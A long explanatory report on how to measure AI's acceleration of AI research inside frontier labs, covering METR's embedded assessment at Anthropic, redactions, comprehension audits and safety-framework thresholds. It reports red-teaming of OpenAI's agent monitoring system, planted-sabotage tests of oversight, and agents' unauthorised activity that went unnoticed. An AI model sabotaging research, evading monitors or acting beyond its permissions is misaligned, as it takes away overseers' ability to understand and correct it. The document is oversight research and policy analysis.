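The share of code written by AI is a poor measure of speed. Suppose two companies each used to produce 100,000 lines of code a month, all written by people. At the first, people now write 20,000 lines and AI writes 80,000, so the total has not changed. At the second, people still write 100,000 and AI adds 400,000. AI's share is 80% at both companies, but the second produces five times as much code as the first.

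Even the second company may not be doing research any faster. The AI might write long-winded code or build tools that nobody would otherwise have bothered with, and people still have to check what it writes. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review had become the bottleneck inside Anthropic. The August risk report stated that Claude was writing a "large majority" of merged code, but expressed doubt that research had doubled in speed.

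Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a broader index in September 2026. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where AI works with no human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. Anthropic calls AL4 "leads". The share of work at AL4 rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic built the index from internal work records, including Slack messages.

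An index like this can exaggerate a change because it counts tasks that cross a threshold. Suppose a task counts as "led" once AI does 70% of it. If AI did 65% of the work on a quarter of all tasks in February and 75% in August, the index would rise from zero to 25% because of a ten-point gain on those tasks. Anthropic also used its own models to rate the records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledged this risk and the lack of a standard method. The index is better evidence that the kind of work Claude does has changed than of the size of the change.

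In *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached a goal it set for itself, to have an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition sets no success rate and no limit on human help, so it is hard to see what result would have shown that OpenAI had missed its goal. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed at least one human intervention, though a system that needs that much help can still be useful.

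The company also counts agent-workdays, each equal to eight hours of running time. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, agents ran for fewer hours than people worked. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* rightly reads the figure as the amount of work OpenAI delegates to agents, not the number of researchers they could replace. An agent may spend eight hours on something a person would finish in one, or fail at it.

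OpenAI's most useful data may be its breakdown of agents' output into six phases of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating results. Use of agents grew in every phase between January and August, but high-level planning remained a minimal part of the text they produced. That fits OpenAI's statement that people still set its research priorities, but it is weak evidence. A decision can take one sentence and the code to carry it out thousands of lines, so AI could have a lot of influence over research decisions even if little of its text is planning.

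Chan and colleagues propose that companies ask the people involved in each major decision, such as whether to launch a training run, whether AI supplied the options and whether they adopted its recommendation largely unchanged. They also propose listing the actions that AI systems may take without human approval. Both measures would help show who is in charge of the research, which code share and agent-hours do not. However, staff may have reason to play down the AI's part, and a rule requiring human approval doesn't show how carefully people review what they approve.

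An overseer can't use any of these series to rank the companies, because Anthropic grades tasks while OpenAI counts running time. Even shares of code are measured differently. Alphabet's 50%, cited by Chan and colleagues, is for new code at Google, while Anthropic's figure is for merged code. But Anthropic's scale and OpenAI's six phases both come from Epoch AI, and a regulator could combine them by asking every company for the level of automation in each phase. It might then learn that AI led 60% of the work of running experiments and 2% of the work of choosing them, which would be far more informative than an overall figure of 26%.

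### Lag and gaming

Most of these indicators describe automation that has already happened, and checking them takes more time. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, found it plausible that the models Anthropic had 16 weeks earlier, on 15 July, had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. If AI development is accelerating, the same delay covers more progress each time.

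An index can also barely rise when automation has its largest effect on the pace of research. A company might automate 95% of its research and still be limited by how quickly people choose experiments. Automating that last step would add only five points to the index, but it would remove the bottleneck. Chan and colleagues warn specifically about this case, and a threshold set at a round number such as 90% would not detect it because the company would already have passed it.

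Publishing a metric also changes what companies want it to show. A high figure for automation can now help sell AI products and attract staff. If a high figure triggered a pause or an inspection, companies would have a reason to keep it low. They could keep a person nominally in charge of each task so that nothing reached AL5, or move AI-led work into a category that the index did not cover. Chan and colleagues suggest that independent organisations verify the figures, or collect some of the data themselves under a standard protocol. These checks address accuracy but not secrecy, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) showed.

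### When two indicators disagree

Consider an invented company that reports two figures to a regulator each January:

| Reading | First January | Second January |
|---|---|---|
| Share of research tasks that AI leads | 20% | 60% |
| Gain in software efficiency over the previous 12 months | 3-fold | 3-fold |

AI seems to have taken over much of the research, yet the research is no faster. The regulator should first check whether the rise to 60% is real. The company may have logged 100 tasks in the first period, 20 of them led by AI, and 200 in the second, 120 of them led by AI. If 100 of the second period's tasks are small jobs that nobody would have done without AI, and AI led all of them, it still led only 20 of the other 100. The index would then have tripled even though AI leads no more of the original kind of work than before. To test for this, the regulator can have outsiders rate the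 same mix of tasks in both periods, as statisticians track prices with a fixed basket of goods. Rating the old records again with the current method would also show whether the raters had become more generous.

If the rise is real, the efficiency figure may not reflect it yet. The figure describes finished models, and ideas that AI worked on in the autumn may not have been used in one. Results from the company's small experiments would show an improvement sooner.

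AI may also be contributing a lot already, even though the figure is flat. Ideas get harder to find, so holding a steady pace takes more effort every year. In the growth model from the previous section, with β at 0.5 and λ at 0.7, a threefold improvement in software cuts the pace of progress to 58% of what it was if research effort stays the same. Keeping the pace steady requires about 2.2 times the effort. If the pace does hold steady and extra staff and experiment compute account for only a 1.5-fold rise in effort, another factor of about 1.5 must come from something else, and AI is the obvious candidate. The acceleration factor would then be exactly one, even though progress would have slowed without AI. The exponents are guesses, so this shows only that a steady pace is compatible with a large contribution from AI.

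Finally, a shortage of chips may be slowing the research. Suppose the outside raters put the AI-led share at 45% on the fixed mix of tasks, and the average experiment now waits six days for chips, up from two. The regulator could then conclude that automation has risen a good deal, though by less than the company reported, and that the chip shortage is probably holding back the results. It should ask when the company's next data centre opens, because research could speed up sharply then even if the AI-led share stays the same.

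## Investigations by outside evaluators inside a company

Outsiders need to see a company's internal records to know what lies behind its published indicators. METR staff had that access at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They asked whether the company's progress had sped up, how much of any speed-up came from AI, and whether some bottleneck would soon stop it. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November.

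### What METR saw

METR called its access to Anthropic unprecedented. The data, which Mowshowitz lists from METR's summary, included benchmark scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks and the amounts agents had spent on them. METR also saw how Anthropic's training efficiency and training compute had changed over time, which staff had produced which advances, how much code they wrote, and what the company spent on running AI agents. It read internal documents about research AI had done autonomously and interviewed about 15 key staff. The interviews covered a wide range of topics, fixed beforehand, but excluded the most sensitive ones. In a few cases Anthropic declined to hand over information.

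METR worked most closely with two Anthropic researchers, who it believed knew more than anyone else there about measuring the acceleration. The researchers collected data, ran analyses and commented on METR's work. Their help probably kept METR from misreading some of the data, but METR also depended on the company for what it saw, and an evaluator in that position can spot a bad argument more easily than it can notice that a dataset is missing.

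METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, an Associated Press story. But it accepts free model access and tokens from the companies it works with, and also uses these for its own research.

Under the terms of the assessment, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from what METR published. METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. For the public version, Anthropic cut most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

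### How METR arrived at "twice as fast"

The main estimate uses the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Because the AECI combines many benchmarks, it can keep rising after AI systems saturate the easier ones. METR calculated an acceleration factor by comparing how fast the score rose before and after October 2025. Thomas's *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles*, a French explainer, gives an invented example in which the index goes from rising 15 points a year to rising 30, so the pace doubles.

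METR's ratio was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that ratio, the index in the invented example would now be rising by 28.5 points a year, with an interval of 22.5 to 42. Thomas points out that the estimate varied even more when METR tried other methods.

METR's overall judgement was therefore less precise than the interval. It estimated that the pace of progress had doubled since the baseline period of March 2024 to October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3. At 1.3, Anthropic gains less than four extra months of progress each year, and at 3 it gains two extra years. The METR staff on the project disagreed, though most settled on a doubling. That result is surprising because returns to research diminish and progress depends heavily on growing compute, so a marked acceleration would probably need a remarkable increase in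 some other input.

The estimate depends partly on models that the public has never used. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* identifies three of them by the codenames Anthropic gave METR. Model 2 finished training in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. Anthropic had reported an acceleration of 1.7 in the system card (the technical document published with a release) for its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR got a higher figure because it added data from newer, unreleased models. Anyone following only released models would have been several months behind, which is a strong argument for inside access. Outsiders also cannot check the newest points on the curve, which strongly affect a slope covering a single year.

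The ratio depends just as much on growth in the earlier period. METR warned that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 might have been unusually low. If the example used a more typical pace of 20 points a year instead of 15, the same 28.5 points would be an acceleration of only 1.4.

The AECI is an index of well-specified tasks that a computer or a language model can grade. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, the Associated Press reporters Chan and Huamani cite METR's caveat that the acceleration might not extend to "messy" tasks, which are harder to define. But METR also had evidence that growth in the AECI had sometimes understated the growth in models' effects on the real world.

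For monitoring the feedback loop, this caveat matters more than the width of the interval. Choosing a research question and judging whether a surprising result is real are messy tasks that people at Anthropic still mostly do. Claude's rate of improvement could double on every task a computer can grade without increasing on these.

### How much of the acceleration came from AI

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR was very uncertain about its guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace has doubled and the guess is right, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI's contribution. But the size of the acceleration is uncertain too. If the pace has risen to only 1.3 times the old rate and AI caused half of the increase, AI adds 15% to the old pace. If the pace has tripled and AI caused 80% of the increase,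 it adds 160%.

METR reached its view partly by elimination. A developer's training compute normally grows every year, and steady growth would produce a steady rise in scores. Compute could therefore explain a faster rise only if it had begun to grow faster, and METR was confident that this was not the cause. METR also relied on what it had seen of Anthropic's research, and on interviews and surveys, which it found consistent with AI having doubled the pace. It thought AI's contribution had grown over time and that other causes had probably played a large role in late 2025.

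Evidence consistent with a doubling may also be consistent with many other possibilities. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR cited no decisive evidence for the cause of the acceleration. Ruling out training compute still leaves possible causes other than AI, such as better data, new training methods and a better organised research team, any of which could have changed in the same months.

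In informal Slack polls in October, people using Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into them and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. The twelvefold figure would fit a doubling of the overall pace of research if AI sped up 55% of the work that much and left the rest unchanged, but nobody knows the actual share, so the polls can't confirm the doubling.

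#### The reasoning-model objection

The best rival explanation comes from the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, who replied to METR's findings in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. On the ordinary Epoch index, the best score across all companies began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, and has risen at a roughly steady rate since. Developers train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and gets rewards for good answers.

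Almost all of the 2024 speed-up came from OpenAI. Anthropic's rate of improvement also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. Nobody credited AI agents with OpenAI's speed-up, because agents in 2024 weren't good enough. So perhaps Anthropic simply got the same boost from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later. As nostalgebraist points out, each company's pace has doubled once, at different times, which doesn't mean the frontier's pace has doubled twice.

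Work by Epoch AI supports the premise that a new training method can speed up AI progress. Epoch found an acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models on three of the four measures it examined. The exception was WeirdML V2, a benchmark that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that this is because recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions, but it also has only about a year of earlier WeirdML results, too little to detect a change reliably.

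METR's view is closer to this objection than the headlines suggest, since it already assigns a large role in late 2025 to causes other than AI. The remaining disagreement is about 2026. A late boost from reinforcement learning would raise the growth rate once, whereas a growing contribution from AI should keep raising it. METR mentions evidence that some growth rates have risen further recently, which favours the AI explanation. It also had Anthropic's historical data on reinforcement learning, so it was much better placed than nostalgebraist to judge how much that had contributed. But a reader who finds nostalgebraist's explanation plausible has little public evidence against it except METR's word, so the 80% figure should carry little weight.

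#### The inference-compute objection

METR's finding on training compute does not answer Dean Ball's objection either, since that concerned the inference compute that runs Anthropic's agents.

This dispute is partly about what counts as AI's contribution. If Anthropic's research speeds up because it runs ten times as many copies of an unchanged model, AI did the extra work, but the speedup came from higher spending and will stop growing when the spending does. If the same number of copies achieve more because the model is better, the gain feeds into the next model, and the self-improvement loop is getting stronger. An overseer would want these effects reported separately. METR saw what Anthropic spent on agents over time, which is a good part of the data needed to separate them.

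### Whether the pace could rise further

METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithmic improvements, data, or compute for training and experiments that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It wrote that it was not confident in this assessment and that its understanding of these possible bottlenecks had changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail.

This is a large caveat, because a few more documents changed METR's mind during the 11-week study, and others might have changed it again. Economists can't yet say whether a shortage of chips for experiments would stall AI self-improvement, and evidence from inside a laboratory would help them most on this question. But according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of various bottlenecks.

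METR was more definite about autonomy. Staff told it that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, not by working fully autonomously, though METR saw some signs that autonomous work would soon play a larger part. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, summarised METR's conclusion as being that AI cannot yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model. METR lists the automation of further research tasks as one reason its estimate of the acceleration might prove too low.

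### What Anthropic removed, and why

McCandlish defended the redactions on the day METR published, in a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that METR had reached them completely independently. He accepted that removing so much makes METR's work harder for others to check, but said Anthropic would not publish exactly what is driving the speed-up. He said this information is commercially sensitive and that publishing it "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the risks that concern METR. He called this a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing, and promised a report with the company's own analysis in the following weeks.

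The argument about a roadmap is serious. If a cheap change in training method had caused much of the acceleration, a public description of it could speed up every competitor within months. But the argument applies less well to totals than to technical recipes. If a company published the share of the acceleration that came from extra spending on agents, rivals would learn little about how to train a model, while the public would learn a good deal about the loop. Commercial sensitivity is a weaker reason for secrecy, particularly for a company that was planning to sell shares to the public that same month.

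METR conceded that the published version was not transparent about the evidence. Much of what METR saw had several plausible interpretations, and both its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to interpret it as a whole. The public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal.

Redaction mattered less in METR's March 2026 review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. The report had five redactions, four of them to protect intellectual property, and METR judged that disclosing any of them would do Anthropic some harm without much improving the public's understanding of the risk. The November assessment concerned the pace of research itself, so the secrets and the safety findings were largely the same facts. This conflict between secrecy and disclosure is likely to arise whenever someone investigates self-improvement.

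Even so, inside access revealed something the public could not have known. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares Anthropic's public and private statements from August about its research speed. In the public risk report, Anthropic said the speed-up was "not yet" a factor of 2, but in the private version it added that it was plausible the speed-up did exceed that figure.

One solution would be to show the full evidence to a few people who can keep it confidential. Mowshowitz thinks members of the US Congress should want to read METR's full report, and he endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that they subpoena Anthropic. A second group of experts with the same access could say whether they reach the same conclusions, and competitors would learn nothing new.

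### From a single study to standing access

In an essay of 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. On 15 October, while the acceleration study was still under way, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company laptops, office space and access to internal systems similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. McCandlish describes the study as separate from this arrangement because the study began well before it.

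Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators keep permanent inspectors in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. It is setting up three tiers, which NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes in a story from Reuters:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
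| First | What a narrow investigation needs | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic may redact, and the evaluator may challenge this in public |
| Third | Close to that of an employee | Similar to the second tier |

METR is the only evaluator in the third tier. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the first tier, where it is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic is also working on an arrangement with Faculty, part of the consultancy Accenture, and has held talks with Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

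#### Access and publication

Even METR's six employees may not see customer data, legally privileged information or details of a model's architecture (its internal design). The last exclusion could matter for measuring acceleration, because a new architecture might let a model learn faster without any help from AI. But Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risks. METR had asked developers in general to allow private interviews with staff, which make it easier for someone to contradict the official account.

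A company that opens its records also has to trust the evaluator's security, and evaluators become more attractive targets as they learn more companies' secrets. METR disclosed in August that earlier in the year attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its publicly accessible infrastructure. METR believed they had reached no sensitive information.

The rules on publication have improved. In the acceleration study, Anthropic could redact anything that was not public. Under the October terms, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents and practices, and it may redact only narrowly defined categories, mostly those that are off limits anyway. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, as long as it does not reveal the content.

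If Anthropic had applied these terms to the acceleration study, it might have had trouble removing material just because the material could help a competitor. That would depend largely on how broadly the company reads "model architecture", and the embedded team's first substantial report will be a better guide to that reading than the announcement. Earlier the same week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets, although one person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open.

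#### Payment and choice of evaluator

According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, evaluators must be independent of the developer and may not, for example, own its shares or take its funding. METR can afford such terms because it had raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. A smaller group without such donors might have to choose between taking a company's money and not doing the work.

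Evaluators can depend on companies for access as well as money. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers, which experts quoted by Reuters see as a threat to independence. An evaluator that publishes a damaging report may worry that it won't be invited back, and METR also needs the companies' cooperation for much of its other research. Banks, by contrast, can't choose their inspectors or send them away. Only a legal duty would put AI evaluators in the same position as bank inspectors.

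#### Continuity and other companies

An acceleration is a change in a rate, so a single study will always leave the latest part of the curve in doubt. Model 4 finished training during METR's 11-week investigation. A team that stays can add each new model as it arrives and see whether the line keeps getting steeper, which would help separate AI's contribution from a late boost by reinforcement learning. The team can also notice when a company changes how it records its work.

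OpenAI has promised to bring in evaluators in a similar way, but METR has reported narrower work there. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent three weeks attacking the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents for misbehaviour. They found a number of new vulnerabilities and published their results on 22 October. In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that commits them to independent evaluations, but an evaluation can involve much less than a permanent team working inside the company with access to its systems.

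So far, Anthropic is the only company whose acceleration outsiders have measured from the inside. Without similar measurements at other companies, it is harder to tell what caused Anthropic's acceleration. If AI agents caused it, OpenAI, which also uses them heavily, should show a second acceleration on top of the one from 2024, perhaps first in unreleased models. METR could look for it with the same kind of data from OpenAI.

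The gap is wider in China. METR has assessed models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, but its *Featured Research* page lists those assessments as having no company involvement. Tests of a released model can show what it is able to do, but not how much of the work on its successor is being done by AI.

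## Human understanding and review of research done by AI

METR found that people still controlled the research at Anthropic, but to stay in control they have to understand what the AI has done. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) points out that none of the figures Anthropic and OpenAI publish about their research measures this understanding. The closest figure is how often people step in to help an agent, but someone may step in because a program crashed, without having read any of the code.

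### The oversight gap

Chan and colleagues define oversight as understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it. Even if a company's staff can do both, they may do little oversight, because review costs money and delays results.

Automation can increase the need for human review while reducing people's ability to do it. Agents produce more code and experiments for people to check, and each decision matters more when progress is fast. Meanwhile, the company may employ fewer researchers, and those who remain may lose the detailed knowledge they once got from doing the work. In randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin, cited by Bodkin and colleagues, programmers who used AI while learning an unfamiliar code library ended up worse at understanding concepts, reading code and debugging, and on average saved no significant time. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has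 written that he barely looks at raw code any more.

Automation can also narrow the gap. If AI takes over routine programming, researchers have more time for review. Agents leave detailed logs, and a company can watch them continuously, which human staff would not accept. Better models may make fewer mistakes. But Chan and colleagues note that researchers might use the saved time to make models more capable, which would create more work to review.

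Suppose that each month a laboratory makes 400 changes to its training code and has 400 hours of reviewers' time. One change in ten has a serious fault, and an hour's review catches 80% of those faults. AI then doubles the number of changes, but the reviewers' hours stay the same. The reviewers now spend half an hour on each change and catch 60% of the faults.

| | Faulty changes | Caught | Missed |
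|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 40 | 32 | 8 |
| Output doubles | 80 | 48 | 32 |
| Output doubles, and new tools make half an hour as good as an hour | 80 | 64 | 16 |
| The same, and AI makes faults half as often | 40 | 32 | 8 |

Doubling the output quadruples the number of missed faults. If the reviewers instead spent a full hour on each of half the changes and ignored the rest, they would miss 48 faults. The rates are invented, but the example shows that better review tools may not be enough on their own. Faults in training code can also end up in the finished model, which must then be retrained to remove them.

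### Review in open-source projects

No frontier laboratory publishes figures on how well its staff understand what AI produces, so Bodkin and colleagues studied 2,135 public code repositories belonging to 224 organisations that develop AI. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were in common use, with the nine months from October 2025 to June 2026. They analysed pull requests, which are proposed changes that other people can review before a project accepts (merges) them. The projects merged between 54,000 and 162,000 pull requests in each quarter studied.

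By the last quarter, 17% of pull requests showed traces of AI tools. The true share is higher because many uses of AI leave no trace. Among 337 regular contributors, the median amount of code submitted per quarter had risen by 183%. The table excludes 42 accounts that merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter.

| | January–March 2024 | June 2026, no AI detected | June 2026, AI detected |
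|---|---|---|---|
| Merged changes that another person reviewed | 77% | 79% | 71% |
| Human comments per 1,000 lines of reviewed code | 3.96 | 1.82 | 1.44 |

People reviewed about as large a share of changes as before, but wrote less than half as many comments per line. The gap between 79% and 71% is less certain, because both figures came to 78% when Bodkin and colleagues weighted projects by their number of core contributors.

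Comments per line fell mostly because changes got larger. The monthly data imply that the average reviewed change grew from about 370 lines in early 2024 to about 630 in the second quarter of 2026, while the average number of comments per change fell only from about 1.45 to 1.14. Reviewers therefore gave each change almost as much visible attention as before, even though it contained far more code.

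For the 42 high-volume accounts, the share of changes reviewed fell from about half to 20%. Much of that fall reflects a change in which projects were in the sample, since the share was still 44% in June for projects active throughout the study.

Bodkin and colleagues call the decline in comments "suggestive of reduced attention", and the data don't support a much stronger conclusion. Automatic checks may now catch trivial errors that people used to comment on, and long-winded AI code would lower the number of comments per line even if reviewers were as careful as ever. Companies' private code may also get more or less review than open-source code.

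### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues propose testing people's understanding directly. An auditor picks a "contribution", a piece of work that changes the company's products or beliefs, such as an experiment and its conclusions or a new training method. It may include hundreds of agent runs. The auditor, ideally an outsider embedded in the company, studies the code and the records of decisions, then calls in the people who directed the work and accepted the results, at short notice so that they can't cram.

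The meeting resembles an oral examination and lasts perhaps ninety minutes. The team may use AI to find and display files, but not to analyse them or to answer questions. Each important aspect of the research needs at least one team member who can answer questions about it. The team must thoroughly understand the design, how the software behaves and why they made their decisions, and must know the findings well. They don't have to explain why a model behaves as it does beyond what the field understands.

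A team fails if it has a single critical gap in its understanding, or a pattern of weak understanding in an important part of the work. Bodkin and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional case, which they generated with Claude and then edited. A team built a system that tests versions of a model and automatically passes the best one to other teams. The team's leader says the system leaves out any test run that stops early. In fact, the code fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so an unfinished run could be selected as the best, and nobody knows whether one has been. The team fails, even though people had reviewed every change to the code and the automatic tests had found no problems.

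In their other fictional case, an engineer can't justify discarding an odd result, but he passes the audit because he can explain what he did and sees the problem when the auditor asks about it. Passing therefore means that people understood the research, which may still be wrong.

If a team fails an audit, the company may not release any system that depends on the contribution, or use it internally, until the team shows the auditors that it has closed the gap in its understanding. If a unit fails repeatedly, it loses its authority to release anything, and the company must withdraw the affected releases. If the gap is less serious, the team passes conditionally and must close it by a deadline. The company may not punish individuals for a failed audit, since that would encourage them to hide what they don't know.

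Requiring people to understand AI's research would limit automation without capping AI's share of the work. A company could leave 95% of its programming to AI as long as people could explain the results, but it could not safely adopt new work faster than its staff could understand it. Nobody knows what level is too high on the metrics of automation, and this approach avoids having to pick one.

The auditors would check only a sample. If 25% of contributions would fail, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, 17 audits have a 58% chance, and reaching 99% takes 90 audits. These odds hardly depend on the total number of contributions, so the number of auditors need not grow with AI's output, but the number of failures they miss does grow. At a 5% failure rate, 1,000 contributions include 50 that would fail, and 10,000 include 500. Random audits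 are therefore much better at detecting a general loss of understanding than at catching one dangerous piece of work. To catch that, the auditors would need to choose what to audit by risk.

Nobody has tried a comprehension audit yet. Bodkin and colleagues suggest a three-month pilot of at least 22 audits, which would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of company staff time, not counting the work of setting up access. That is a small amount of time for a frontier laboratory. A pilot with few failures would be hard to interpret, because it could mean either that the staff understood their work well or that the questions were too easy. The pilot also would not commit the company to anything, so its willingness to abide by the audits would only really be tested when a failed audit held up an important release.

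### Planted faults and past defects

Chan and colleagues propose measuring how well a company's checks work through "oversight red-teaming". The company instructs an AI system to subvert research in a sealed-off copy of its working environment, then counts how many attempts the checks catch. The outside evaluators' three-week attack on OpenAI's monitoring system was a similar exercise. Such a test measures the detection rate but not how often an AI system would attempt sabotage without being told to, and the artificial setting may change how the system behaves.

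In a retrospective, the company takes a random sample of AI's past work and records what kind of review each item received, what defects were found, when they were found, and how serious they were. If defects increasingly surface only after the code is in use, review is falling behind. Companies would first need to agree on what counts as a defect, which is harder for a scientific analysis than for a program.

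The two measures would be more useful together. Suppose reviewers catch 45 of 60 planted faults, or 75%, and find 30 real ones in the same period. If real faults are as easy to spot as planted ones, there were about 40 real faults and 10 got through. If only two of those have turned up since, the company has good reason to keep looking. Real faults may well be harder to spot, in which case more than 10 got through.

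Without planted faults, a company can count only the problems that someone has noticed. In July 2026, OpenAI did not notice large-scale unauthorised activity by its agents until one of the targets, another AI company, began tracking the attack. (National Law Review describes the failure without naming OpenAI.) An incident count made by OpenAI just before then would have omitted this activity.

### Human approval of research decisions

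Anthropic has said it is considering human approval for some research decisions. In a sense, people there already approve a lot, including the output of tasks that Claude "leads". Bodkin and colleagues object that Anthropic's definition of "leads" doesn't require the person to understand what they are approving.

National Law Review suggests that companies require documented human approval before a model may modify itself or build its successor. It also suggests naming a senior person who answers for each highly autonomous system and has the authority to pause it, just as brokerage firms must name the people who supervise their automated trading. Requiring approval would work best for a small number of important decisions, such as whether to start a large training run, because a reviewer can study five requests a month carefully but would approve most of 500 daily code changes without studying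 them.

For now, companies have a commercial reason to keep people who understand the work. Dario Amodei wrote on 30 November 2026, in the post announcing Anthropic's waiting period, that models cannot yet build their successors without human intervention and understanding. He added that they could be able to soon, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Once they can, human understanding will slow a company down without being necessary for progress, and competition will push companies to do without it. A rule on human approval would matter most then, but it would also be hardest to keep.

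### Using AI to review AI

Laboratories already rely on AI reviewers. Bodkin and colleagues quote a pseudonymous OpenAI researcher who wrote that staff have no real choice but to ask another copy of the model to read the first one's output. An AI reviewer can read every line at any hour and point a person to the few changes that most need attention.

A reviewer may miss faults because it has the same blind spots as the author. If two reviewers each miss 20% of faults and their mistakes are unrelated, only 4% of faults get past both. If they miss the same faults, 20% get through, and the second review adds confidence without catching anything more. Copies of one model have had the same training, so they may well misread an ambiguous instruction in the same way. A company could measure how much their mistakes overlap by planting faults and counting those that both reviewers miss.

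Bodkin and colleagues argue that AI review is no substitute for human understanding unless someone proves it adequate. But nobody has proved human review adequate either, and a tired person skimming 600 lines may well catch less than a model does. The better argument for human understanding is that people need it to decide when to stop. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control* reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued in November that even an AI system designed to follow instructions could become difficult to control if people can no longer understand its decisions.

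AI reviewers are also a security problem. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) warn that AI research agents have insider access to a laboratory's most sensitive code, data and models. Someone who compromised an agent could subtly influence the systems it helps to build. An AI reviewer needs to see much of the same material, so it adds another insider. If it runs on the same model as the agents it checks, whatever corrupted them may have corrupted it too.

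A company can reduce this risk by letting the reviewer read code but not change it. A reviewer built on a different model would help more, and would probably share fewer blind spots with the model that did the research. But the strongest models with a different training history belong to competitors, and few companies will want a competitor's model reading their research.

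## Thresholds that are meant to trigger action

A company can measure its own acceleration, or find that its staff no longer follow the research, without having to act. Any duty to act would have to come from its safety framework, a published policy that ties safeguards to stated capability levels. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a framework with at least one threshold for self-improvement.

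### The companies' definitions

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July. The threshold is met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. It is also met if there is "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress for reasons that probably relate to automated AI research. The table compares this policy with the frameworks that OpenAI and Google DeepMind published in 2025.

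| Framework | Threshold | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | AI could replace all research staff, or progress doubles and automation is a plausible cause | More security research, logging and alignment testing; risk reports with outside review |
| OpenAI, April 2025, "High" | AI helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Tighter security |
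| OpenAI, April 2025, "Critical" | A superhuman AI researcher, or a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025, acceleration | The use of AI has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | Stronger security |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025, automation | AI can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a comparable cost | Stronger security still |

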